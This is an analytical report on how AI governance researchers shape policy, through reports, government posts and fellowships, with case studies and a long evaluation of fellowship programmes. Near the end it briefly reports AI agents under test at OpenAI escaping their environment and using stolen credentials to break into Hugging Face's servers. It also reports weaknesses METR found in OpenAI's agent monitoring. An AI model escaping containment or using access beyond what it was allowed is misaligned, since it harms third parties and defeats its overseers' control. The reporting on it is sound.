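Taking a public position may damage an adviser's credibility less than many scientists fear. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), an experiment in a national survey, found no significant sign of such damage. The Canadian analysts trusted advocacy groups least of all, but they were judging organisations that exist to take positions, while the survey tested what the public thought of an individual scientist who took one. Advisers can probably say openly what they would do about floods and officials in the ministry will still listen, though this will be harder if they work for an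 organisation whose reports always reach the same conclusion.

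## Which channels has AI governance research worked through so far?

AI governance researchers have written reports, testified to legislators, joined governments and drafted rules, so the field offers cases of both channels. But *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, says that a significant part of the field's key work is unpublished, and estimates that the review captures at most 70% of the research. Private memos may therefore have influenced decisions without leaving a public record. Six decisions are documented well enough to examine what researchers had written, who took it to officials, what else could explain the decision, and whether the decision lasted.

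### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. Regulators like this measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a compute threshold identifies models that may deserve closer scrutiny.

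| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Main duties above it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report training plans and safety test results to the government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
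| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with the heaviest duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |

The US order also required companies to report data centres that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. At full speed, such a centre would reach the threshold for models in under twelve days.

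*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold regulators might use. The White House used the same number less than four months later. The paper may have influenced that choice, but there were only a few round numbers to choose from. The largest models at the time had probably taken around 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so anyone who wanted to cover the next generation but not the current one might have picked 10²⁶. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, where some of the paper's authors worked, could also have suggested the number to officials directly.

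The evidence of who helped write the order is better. In a hostile letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's reply that its purpose is to do research and share it.

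Cruz adds that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. But Alstott testified only six weeks before President Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping with the draft, the testimony may have described provisions already planned for the order.

A draft provision counts as part of the report channel, but RAND had unusually good access because Alstott and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had both worked in the Biden White House. An unknown institute with the same text might not have got anyone there to read it.

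#### Licensing failed with similar support

Some of the same people also promoted licensing for companies that build advanced AI. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had seen it. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Alstott called the plan "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Matheny and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security also recommended licensing, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in their framework for a law.

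The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing law. The proposal had a written plan, credible advocates and sympathetic senators, but it would have required far more of companies than a reporting rule. It also needed a vote in Congress, while Biden could sign the executive order alone.

#### Why the number outlasted the order

A RAND paper of April 2024, which Cruz quotes, warned that Biden's executive order on AI "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider legislation. The Republican platform promised that summer to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office.

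By then the threshold had spread. EU negotiators had agreed on theirs in December 2023, and California lawmakers had already tried to pass a law based on 10²⁶ operations. Neither effort depended on anyone staying in the White House. But the researchers behind the idea kept working on it. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024), written at GovAI, drew on shared memos and a year of discussions with governments and others. Heim then co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how the AI Act's threshold should work, which the European Commission's science service published. These researchers influenced the threshold as outside advisers, and the laws in turn gave them new questions to study.

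### Chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the US government stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes. It also restricted equipment and expertise that China could use to make its own advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls this the most expansive export control action in decades.

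Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, had been arguing for such controls for more than two years. Carrick Flynn published a brief on export controls for AI in February 2020. That September, Matheny, CSET's founding director, urged Congress to seek joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment. Saif Khan wrote several reports on the chip supply chain.

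Several of them then joined the government. Khan went to the National Security Council in April 2021. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The news site Semafor described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. If so, the same small group wrote the reports and took their ideas into government, and an official at the National Security Council who read Khan's work could also ask Khan about it.

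The United States might have restricted chip exports without CSET. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, compares Biden's rules to the Trump administration's measures against the Chinese company Huawei, though Biden's covered far more firms. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had also replaced the old aim of staying a few steps ahead of rivals on a "sliding scale" with the aim of keeping the largest lead possible. A government with that aim would have had good reason to hire people who had studied chips.

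CSET's influence is easier to see in the design of the rule than in the decision to have one. The rule singled out chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, which is what developers need to train large AI models. Hostility to China alone would not explain that design, which required people who understood AI hardware. The rule still left a gap. Nvidia soon made versions for China with slower connections, and the government had to tighten the rule a year later.

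The government also followed the researchers' written advice only in part. In a 2020 Brookings paper, Khan and Flynn proposed keeping China dependent on imported chips by denying it the machines to make them. The 2022 rule restricted the machines but also cut China off from many of the chips. A civil servant working only from the paper might have written a different rule.

Matheny later claimed some influence from outside government too. At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, he said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This is only modest evidence, because he was telling his own staff about their achievements.

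The chip export controls have outlasted the executive order, but the Trump administration has loosened them. In May 2025 it rescinded a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. It kept the basic controls on China, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed, to approved Chinese buyers.

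### Hiring testers in Britain

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to help Britain build and adopt them safely. A few weeks later researchers from several companies and institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which argued for testing models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The paper came too late to influence the decision to create the taskforce, but it may help to explain why the taskforce's main work by the autumn was testing advanced models for such dangers. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

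Jade Leung was one of the paper's authors, along with Anderljung and Allan Dafoe. She had helped lead GovAI when it was at Oxford, then worked on governance at OpenAI, and became the institute's chief technology officer. In 2025 she became the prime minister's adviser on AI as well. Her career includes training, credentialing and placement, and no public evidence can show how much each contributed.

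Sunak largely knew what sort of people he was choosing. Ian Hogarth, the investor he appointed to run the taskforce, had just published a newspaper essay about the dangers of racing to build "God-like AI". Politico later claimed that Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI were largely dominated by researchers linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and whose members often worry about extreme risks. The prime minister's choice of leader probably explains much of the change in direction, and the researchers Hogarth recruited made it possible to carry out that change.

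No report could have replaced people here, because testing a model takes engineers who know how to do it. A government persuaded by *Model evaluation for extreme risks* would still have had to hire such engineers, probably from the same small field. The institute survived the change of government in July 2024. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more weight on crime and national security. The institute began without legal power to make companies hand over their models, so its influence depended on their cooperation.

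GovAI treats placing people in such bodies as part of its purpose. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes producing analysis and developing talent as the two ways it helps decision-makers, and lists the institute among its alumni's destinations. GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* gives a longer list that includes the National Security Council and the EU's AI Office, but it combines alumni, affiliates and staff, and doesn't show whether they worked in government before or after GovAI.

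### Drafting Europe's code

The EU AI Act requires companies to manage serious risks from their most capable models but leaves most of the details to a code of practice. In 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on how companies should manage risk internally. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and its vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British institute.

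Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners could comment on successive drafts. The final code, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, test their models against it and report the results to the AI Office.

In this case, experts were placed in a role so that they could write a document. They could put their own research into the code without first persuading an official to read it, but only while the drafting lasted. Their freedom was also limited because the code had to fit the Act and companies could refuse to sign it. If the experts had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Europe would therefore have had something like the code anyway, so the experts influenced what the code contained rather than whether Europe had one.

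Some of that content was already common practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, partly under the influence of researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An able lawyer with no background in AI governance could have copied the basic idea from those companies. Specialists probably added more on questions where company practice varied, such as when to bring in outside testers. METR now gives the AI Office technical assistance, so officials still have outside help in applying the code.

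Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but it is backed by a binding Act, so it is better protected than Biden's order was.

### Four months in the White House

Dean Ball was a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and wrote a widely read newsletter on AI policy. He joined the White House science office in April 2025 and became the main staff drafter of *America's AI Action Plan*. He left in August, a few weeks after the administration published the plan, and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank.

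Ball's case suggests that someone can shape policy from a short-lived post if they hold it while the policy is being drafted. His newsletter seems to have served mainly as a credential that showed the administration how he thought about AI. The post then let him write policy directly.

Trump had set the direction before Ball arrived. In January 2025 he had given his staff 180 days to produce a plan for keeping America dominant in AI, and the public had sent in more than 10,000 comments. Three senior officials signed the finished plan. Almost any drafter they chose would have written in favour of faster data-centre construction, fewer regulations and more exports.

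Ball's influence would be easier to see in proposals that this agenda did not obviously require. The plan called for research into how AI models work internally, government testing of models for national security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. Ball had written sympathetically about some of these concerns, but other officials and many outside groups shared them, so the inclusion of these proposals is weak evidence of his influence.

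The plan also created work for researchers who had no part in drafting it. It directs the Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on jobs, and GovAI's 2025 research included ways to do this. If the department adopts any of them, a report will have influenced policy because an earlier decision created demand for it.

Like Ball, most of Biden's top AI officials have gone to think tanks or universities since leaving office, according to Pirate Wires, and some have gone to AI companies.

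### California's second attempt

The strongest example of influence through a document comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against disasters and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. Newsom then sought advice on a better approach from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment.

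The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. In July Wiener amended SB 53, a narrower bill, to add disclosure and incident reporting, and his office said the changes followed the report. Newsom signed the bill in September.

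The same governor rejected one of Senator Wiener's bills and signed another a year later. None of the report's three leaders had to take a job in Wiener's office or the governor's. The governor had asked a defined question and had the power to act on the answer, which is close to the conditions Carol Weiss thought necessary for research to settle a decision.

But SB 53 dropped much of what companies had most disliked about SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, so Newsom might have signed this weaker bill without any report. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added its whistleblower protections at the end of February, both before the draft report came out in March, so the report can't have prompted him to try again.

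Newsom's choice of experts also mattered. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so her support for some regulation carried more weight with the bill's critics than another paper from its supporters would have. The report relied partly on credentialing, because the same recommendations from unknown authors would have given Newsom less political cover.

The details of the bill are stronger evidence of the report's influence. Within weeks of the report's final version, the rewritten bill adopted several of its recommendations, which lawmakers would not have needed to do if they had only wanted a milder law. The final law still uses compute but combines it with a revenue test for the heaviest duties, in line with the report's advice against relying on compute alone. It does not require independent audits, although the report had made a case for outside assessment.

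The federal government could still undo SB 53, even though the report persuaded the people it was written for. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard. If Congress passes a standard that overrides state laws, SB 53 could lose its force.

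### The backlash against funded experts

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had also provided almost all of CSET's money. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to cover such salaries.

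*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) had already described a similar practice, in which Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salaries of White House science staff. But the Horizon fellows were unusually close to the people writing AI laws. The three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office.

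Critics objected to the funder's interests and priorities. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman, thought that paying through Horizon helped hide where the fellows came from.

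Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. He also said strict rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. RAND and CSET said donors had no control over their findings.

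Some of the evidence counts against Horizon's account of its selection. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The simplest version of the critics' case, that the network existed to serve Anthropic, has problems too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, while researchers funded by Open Philanthropy were promoting it.

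There is much less evidence about what the fellows changed. Spokespeople for the senators said that fellows worked under supervision or had little to do with AI policy, but they would probably have said this whether or not it was true. Zwetsloot said that Congress would ideally employ its own permanent experts, and that it needed them partly to avoid "being overpowered by corporate lobbying". Without those experts or a funded fellow, a senator might have relied on briefings from lobbyists.

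#### Republican critics and export controls

The criticism became more partisan after Biden's executive order. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance to become an "influence operation", according to Liberty Nation, a conservative site. In September 2024 Cruz demanded that RAND name everyone who had worked on the order. His letter raised the drafting and funding, which RAND had partly acknowledged, but also made much broader accusations that RAND had helped the government censor Americans.

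In 2025 attention moved to chip exports. The Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate put the proposal in its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version. Horizon said that host offices alone decided what its fellows worked on and that its fellows and donors had a range of political views. By then it had placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats, and the Heritage Foundation had also taken some.

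In April 2026 the Examiner used government records to revisit Buchanan's appointment. Georgetown kept paying his salary while he was at the White House, but the government reimbursed it every month, unlike under Horizon's arrangement. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper accepted that his ties to CSET did not mean donors had dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

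It is hard to say whether the backlash reduced the experts' influence. Trump would probably have revoked Biden's order even if RAND had not worked on it, because his party had promised to. But the disputes show a disadvantage of working through people. Opponents of export controls can answer a CSET report by attacking its evidence, but a former CSET employee in the White House also gives them an employment history and a donor to attack. The attacks are worse when the help was kept private and later comes out, as RAND found with both the licensing plan and the order.

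Groups that rely on public advocacy have come under pressure as well. *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* reports that in 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to seven of its critics, including Encode, a non-profit that supported SB 53. OpenAI asked Encode for communications about the bill. The company said it wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating, after several opposed its restructuring while Musk was suing to stop it.

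### Experts inside companies

AI companies make many of the decisions that governance researchers hope to influence, and they employ some of those researchers. Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, worked at OpenAI for more than six years, until October 2024, and led a team that studied how the company and society should prepare for highly capable AI. The job gave him access to the company, but he said that OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish and that people often dismissed warnings from industry as hype (Fortune, 2024). A researcher who later left OpenAI's economics team also accused the company of holding back research, which OpenAI denied (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*).

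A more serious dispute followed a security failure in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

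The researchers and OpenAI disagree about why the researchers were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

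In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns to the press about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest model. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be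 partly true if the three broke rules that also made it harder to work with outside auditors.

In August, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. It had already dissolved two other safety groups. An expert in a company can lose influence through dismissal, reorganisation or limits on publishing, and has fewer protections than a judge or a central banker with a fixed term.

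The auditors did not immediately lose access, although the three had feared they might. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in which a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. Some or all of that work may have taken place before the dismissals, so it offers only limited reassurance about what OpenAI will allow in future.

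## What do AI policy fellowships add to what would have happened anyway?

Horizon's critics and defenders both assume that its fellows would not have been in those Senate offices without it. That is nearly true by definition for the first year, because Horizon finds the post and pays the salary. It is harder to know whether a fellowship changes who works in AI policy two or five years later, and almost nobody has tried to find out.

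### How the programmes work

Horizon and TechCongress place people in working policy offices. According to the call for 2027 fellows in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Those selected train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend about two months finding a host, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Horizon spends up to $153,000 a year on a mid-level fellow's salary, benefits money and allowances, not counting the cost of its own staff.

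TechCongress does something similar for technologists, but only in Congress. Its 2026 cohort, the sixteenth, has 15 people in House and Senate offices, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Fellows help write bills and prepare hearings, and they can apply without government experience.

GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and ERA, a programme in Cambridge, England, run shorter fellowships built around a project. GovAI fellows explore the field for two weeks before settling on a research question with a supervisor, according to *Winter Fellowship 2026*. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes a written task, a recorded interview and a live interview for applicants, then two weeks of events in Washington and ten weeks of work under a mentor for fellows. More than half of IAPS's last cohort stayed on for another 4 to 12 weeks. ERA interviews applicants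 twice and gives each fellow a weekly hour with an outside specialist, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Programme | Length and place | Pay | Recent or planned intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 6 or 12 months, renewable; Washington | $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000+ a year, by experience | 35 in 2026 |
| TechCongress | A year for mid-career fellows; Washington | Stipend that varies with experience | 15 in 2026 |
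| GovAI | 3 months; London or Washington | $21,000 in Washington | 81 in 2025 |
| IAPS | 3 months; Washington, London or remote | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 for those in an office | Up to 45 in spring 2027 |
| ERA | 10 weeks; Cambridge | £10,000 | 30–35 in winter 2027, including technical researchers |

The three shorter programmes don't normally place fellows in government posts, so they can affect policy only through what fellows learn, the standing they gain, and the jobs they find afterwards. GovAI and IAPS have also added tracks for people who would rather run events or manage projects than do research.

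GovAI also offers cheaper training. Its U.S. AI Policy Program takes five hours a week for twelve weeks and is free for people who already work in government or think tanks. It is more like Henry Manne's economics course for judges than a fellowship, and participants don't take a post from anyone else. The evidence on an earlier version is thin. Sixteen people finished it, and 90% of those who answered a survey would strongly recommend it.

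### What the published rates leave out

GovAI received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. Its annual report lists 81 fellows, although the director's introduction to the report gives 74. If 81 is correct, GovAI accepted about one applicant in 220. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields.

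Horizon reports a higher figure. In its 2027 call, it says that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. A year earlier it reported 100%, but that included people who went to graduate school, so the apparent fall may only be a change of definition. These percentages also cover few alumni, since Horizon had placed only a little over 80 fellows between 2022 and the start of its 2026 cohort. TechCongress reports that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector.

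None of these rates measures what a programme achieved, because a programme that accepts fewer than one applicant in a hundred can choose people who would have succeeded without it. The acceptance rate may exaggerate how selective the programmes are, because applying has become easy. TechCongress has had to warn applicants that relying too heavily on a language model hides who they are. But GovAI would have had about 22 serious applicants for each place even if nine in ten of its applications were hopeless.

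Some fellows already work in AI policy before the fellowship begins. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes someone at the UK AI Security Institute who leads its work with national security agencies, and an Australian official who helped set up that country's equivalent. If they are still in AI policy next year, the fellowship will have done little to keep them there, though it may have made them better at their jobs. A Marine Corps pilot in the same cohort would be a more informative case.

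Several programmes can also count the same person. One of the 2026 IAPS fellows had just finished a fellowship at GovAI, and two had been through MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* features Claire Dennis, who went from ERA to a year at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Both organisations can list her as an alumna, so a foundation that adds up its grantees' lists will count her twice.

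### Counting only what the programme added

In an invented example, a programme spends $6 million on 80 fellows, and a year later 48 of them work in AI governance. If 36 of the 80 would have been in the field anyway, the programme added 12 people, at a cost of $500,000 each. Dividing the money by all 48 gives only $125,000 a person.

Nobody observes how many people would have been there anyway, and the cost per added person depends heavily on that number. If it is 24 rather than 36, each added person costs $250,000, and if it is 44, each costs $1.5 million. The programme would publish the same 60% in every case.

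Displacement can also reduce the gain. When a fellow takes a job at a safety institute, another candidate doesn't get it. If that runner-up was just as good and leaves the field, the field gains nobody, but if they take another post that would have stayed empty, it still gains one person. If half of the 12 added fellows each replaced an equally good candidate who then left, the gain would fall to six people, at a cost of $1 million each.

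Half is a guess, and the true share depends on whether the field is short of people or jobs. GovAI's director writes that key institutions, especially in government, don't have enough expert staff, which would mean little displacement. Yet 18,000 applications suggest that many people want to do this work. Both could be true if most applicants lack the skills. GovAI also lists operations staff, communications staff and research managers among the people most in demand, so a new policy researcher probably displaces someone more often than a new research manager does.

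Horizon fellows should displace fewer other candidates during their placements than afterward. Horizon pays their salaries, so a Senate office can take a fellow without giving up another hire. (This also makes Horizon's near-perfect placement rate less impressive, since hosts don't have to pay the fellows they choose.) Once the funding ends, former fellows compete for jobs like everyone else.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits. The 36 who would have entered the field anyway may have arrived a year sooner or become better at the work, and a fellow who gets a job may do it better than the runner-up would have. Fellows at GovAI also write research, which may be useful whatever they do next. Dividing GovAI's 2025 spending of $11.9 million by its 81 fellows gives about $147,000 each, but this overstates the cost per fellow because much of the money paid for GovAI's own researchers.

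### Fellows compared with finalists

The best way so far to estimate the missing number has been to follow people who nearly got a fellowship. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) did this in *Getting Your Foot in the Door* for four American schemes that bring people into government: the Presidential Management Fellows Program, Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project. They used public professional profiles to reconstruct the careers of 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts. Then they compared how each group's employment changed after the fellowship, much as Ash and colleagues did with judges before and after Manne's course.

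In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank, but it was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed overall. Finalists were more likely to work elsewhere, especially at universities and schools, where the gap was 12 points.

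That is a large effect, and good news for this kind of programme. But 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point in the following years. A programme that took credit for every fellow who later held a government job would overstate its effect, because many of them would have got one anyway.

The 30-point estimate may be too high, because the finalists were not chosen at random. Finalists in the Presidential Management programme still had to get hired by an agency, and in recent years agencies commonly took only about half of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Those hired may have interviewed better or tried harder to get in. Comparing changes over time can't correct for these differences, because they first matter when people look for a government job.

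The result also applies better to some AI fellowships than to others. Fellows in the four schemes worked inside government for a year or two, and in some schemes the agency could then hire fellows directly. Horizon and TechCongress are fairly similar to these schemes, but three months of research at GovAI or IAPS is not. Linos and colleagues think slow, confusing recruitment keeps out many people who would like to serve, since the US federal government takes 98 days on average to fill a job, more than twice as long as private employers. If they are right, Horizon's introductions and salaries may matter more than its lessons in memo writing, but Linos and colleagues couldn't test which part of a fellowship made the difference.

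#### Fifty years of science fellows

Many American science fellowships are modeled on the one that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run since 1973, which sends scientists and engineers to work in the federal government for a year. It began with seven fellows and had 281 in 2024–25, according to AAAS's *Program History*. California's science council copied it for the state legislature in 2009, with a matching grant of $3.5 million from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation (Alberts, 2025).

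According to AAAS figures quoted by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, about 40–50% of fellows continue in policy the following year, though not always in the federal government. Another 20–25% return to the sector they came from, and the remaining 20–25% move on to something new. AAAS also reports on its alumni site that 88% gained lasting professional connections and 76% continued to advocate for a specific policy. It gives no comparison group for any of these figures. The scheme's age and its imitators are good evidence that scientists and government offices value it, but they don't show how many of the fellows would have moved into policy anyway.

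Over 90% of Horizon's alumni work in policy, about twice the share for AAAS, but some of that gap may come from whom each program selects. Horizon looks for people who want to start a policy career, while many AAAS fellows have a research career to go back to. Suppose 45 of 100 AAAS fellows stay in policy and 5 would have gone into it without the fellowship, while 90 of 100 Horizon fellows stay and 60 would have gone into it anyway. AAAS would then have added 40 people and Horizon 30. A chemist who goes back to the laboratory after a year in Congress isn't necessarily a loss to policy either, because the next committee that needs a chemist can ask them for advice.

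Medical research funders have more experience with comparison groups. The US National Institutes of Health funds scholarships for disadvantaged undergraduates. Mathematica's *The NIH Undergraduate Scholarship Program* found that scholars were progressing towards research careers at substantially higher rates than finalists who got no award.

Comparing fellows with applicants who didn't take part can mislead. In 2024 the National Cancer Institute surveyed 189 alumni of its cancer prevention fellowship and 52 well-qualified applicants who had been interviewed but never took part. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* reports that 92% of the applicants had finished their postdoctoral work since 2010, whereas some alumni had finished as early as 1987. The alumni had therefore had longer to become senior, with or without the fellowship. Some of the applicants had also turned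 down a place, perhaps because they had better options.

Whether fellows stay in government also depends on what is available to them when the fellowship ends. Sarah Schacht studied three older programs that brought technologists into the American public sector, including the Presidential Innovation Fellows, and concluded that they needed to do more to keep people in government after their "tour of duty", according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*.

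### Better ways to find out

AI fellowships could run the finalist comparison themselves, because they already score applicants. The fairest version compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it in the same year. Comparing rejected candidates with each other also helps. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006), which assessed an award for biomedical researchers, used two comparison groups, "top-ranked" and "competitive" candidates. If rejected candidates who ranked highly do much better than other rejected candidates, the selectors can evidently spot people who will succeed without the award, and selection probably explains more of the winners' success.

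A lottery would be more convincing. A programme with 80 places might accept its 40 best applicants outright, then draw lots for the other 40 places among the next 80. Selectors can rarely be confident that the 75th-best applicant is better than the 95th, though they may still dislike leaving the choice to chance. The result would apply only to borderline candidates, who may gain more than the top 40 because the top 40 have other options.

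Rejected applicants may also join a rival programme. If half the people GovAI turns down go to IAPS or ERA, comparing them with GovAI's fellows will show what GovAI adds over the alternatives, which could be very little even if fellowships in general do a lot of good. A GovAI donor might want to know that, but a foundation that pays for several programmes needs to know what happens to people who get no fellowship at all.

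Small cohorts are a bigger obstacle. In the invented example, 60% of fellows are in the field, and 45% would have been there anyway. If a programme compared 80 fellows with 80 similar finalists and found exactly those shares, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about zero to 30 percentage points. The programme would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap. A lottery with 40 winners a year would take more than four years to reach that number, so programmes would do better to pool their results, as Linos and colleagues did with four schemes.

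Following people for five years should take little effort. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* describes how a Canadian health fellowship tracked 87 of its 91 alumni through social media without contacting any of them about their jobs. GovAI has just built its first full database of what its alumni went on to do. If GovAI added finalists to the database, it would have the start of a comparison group.

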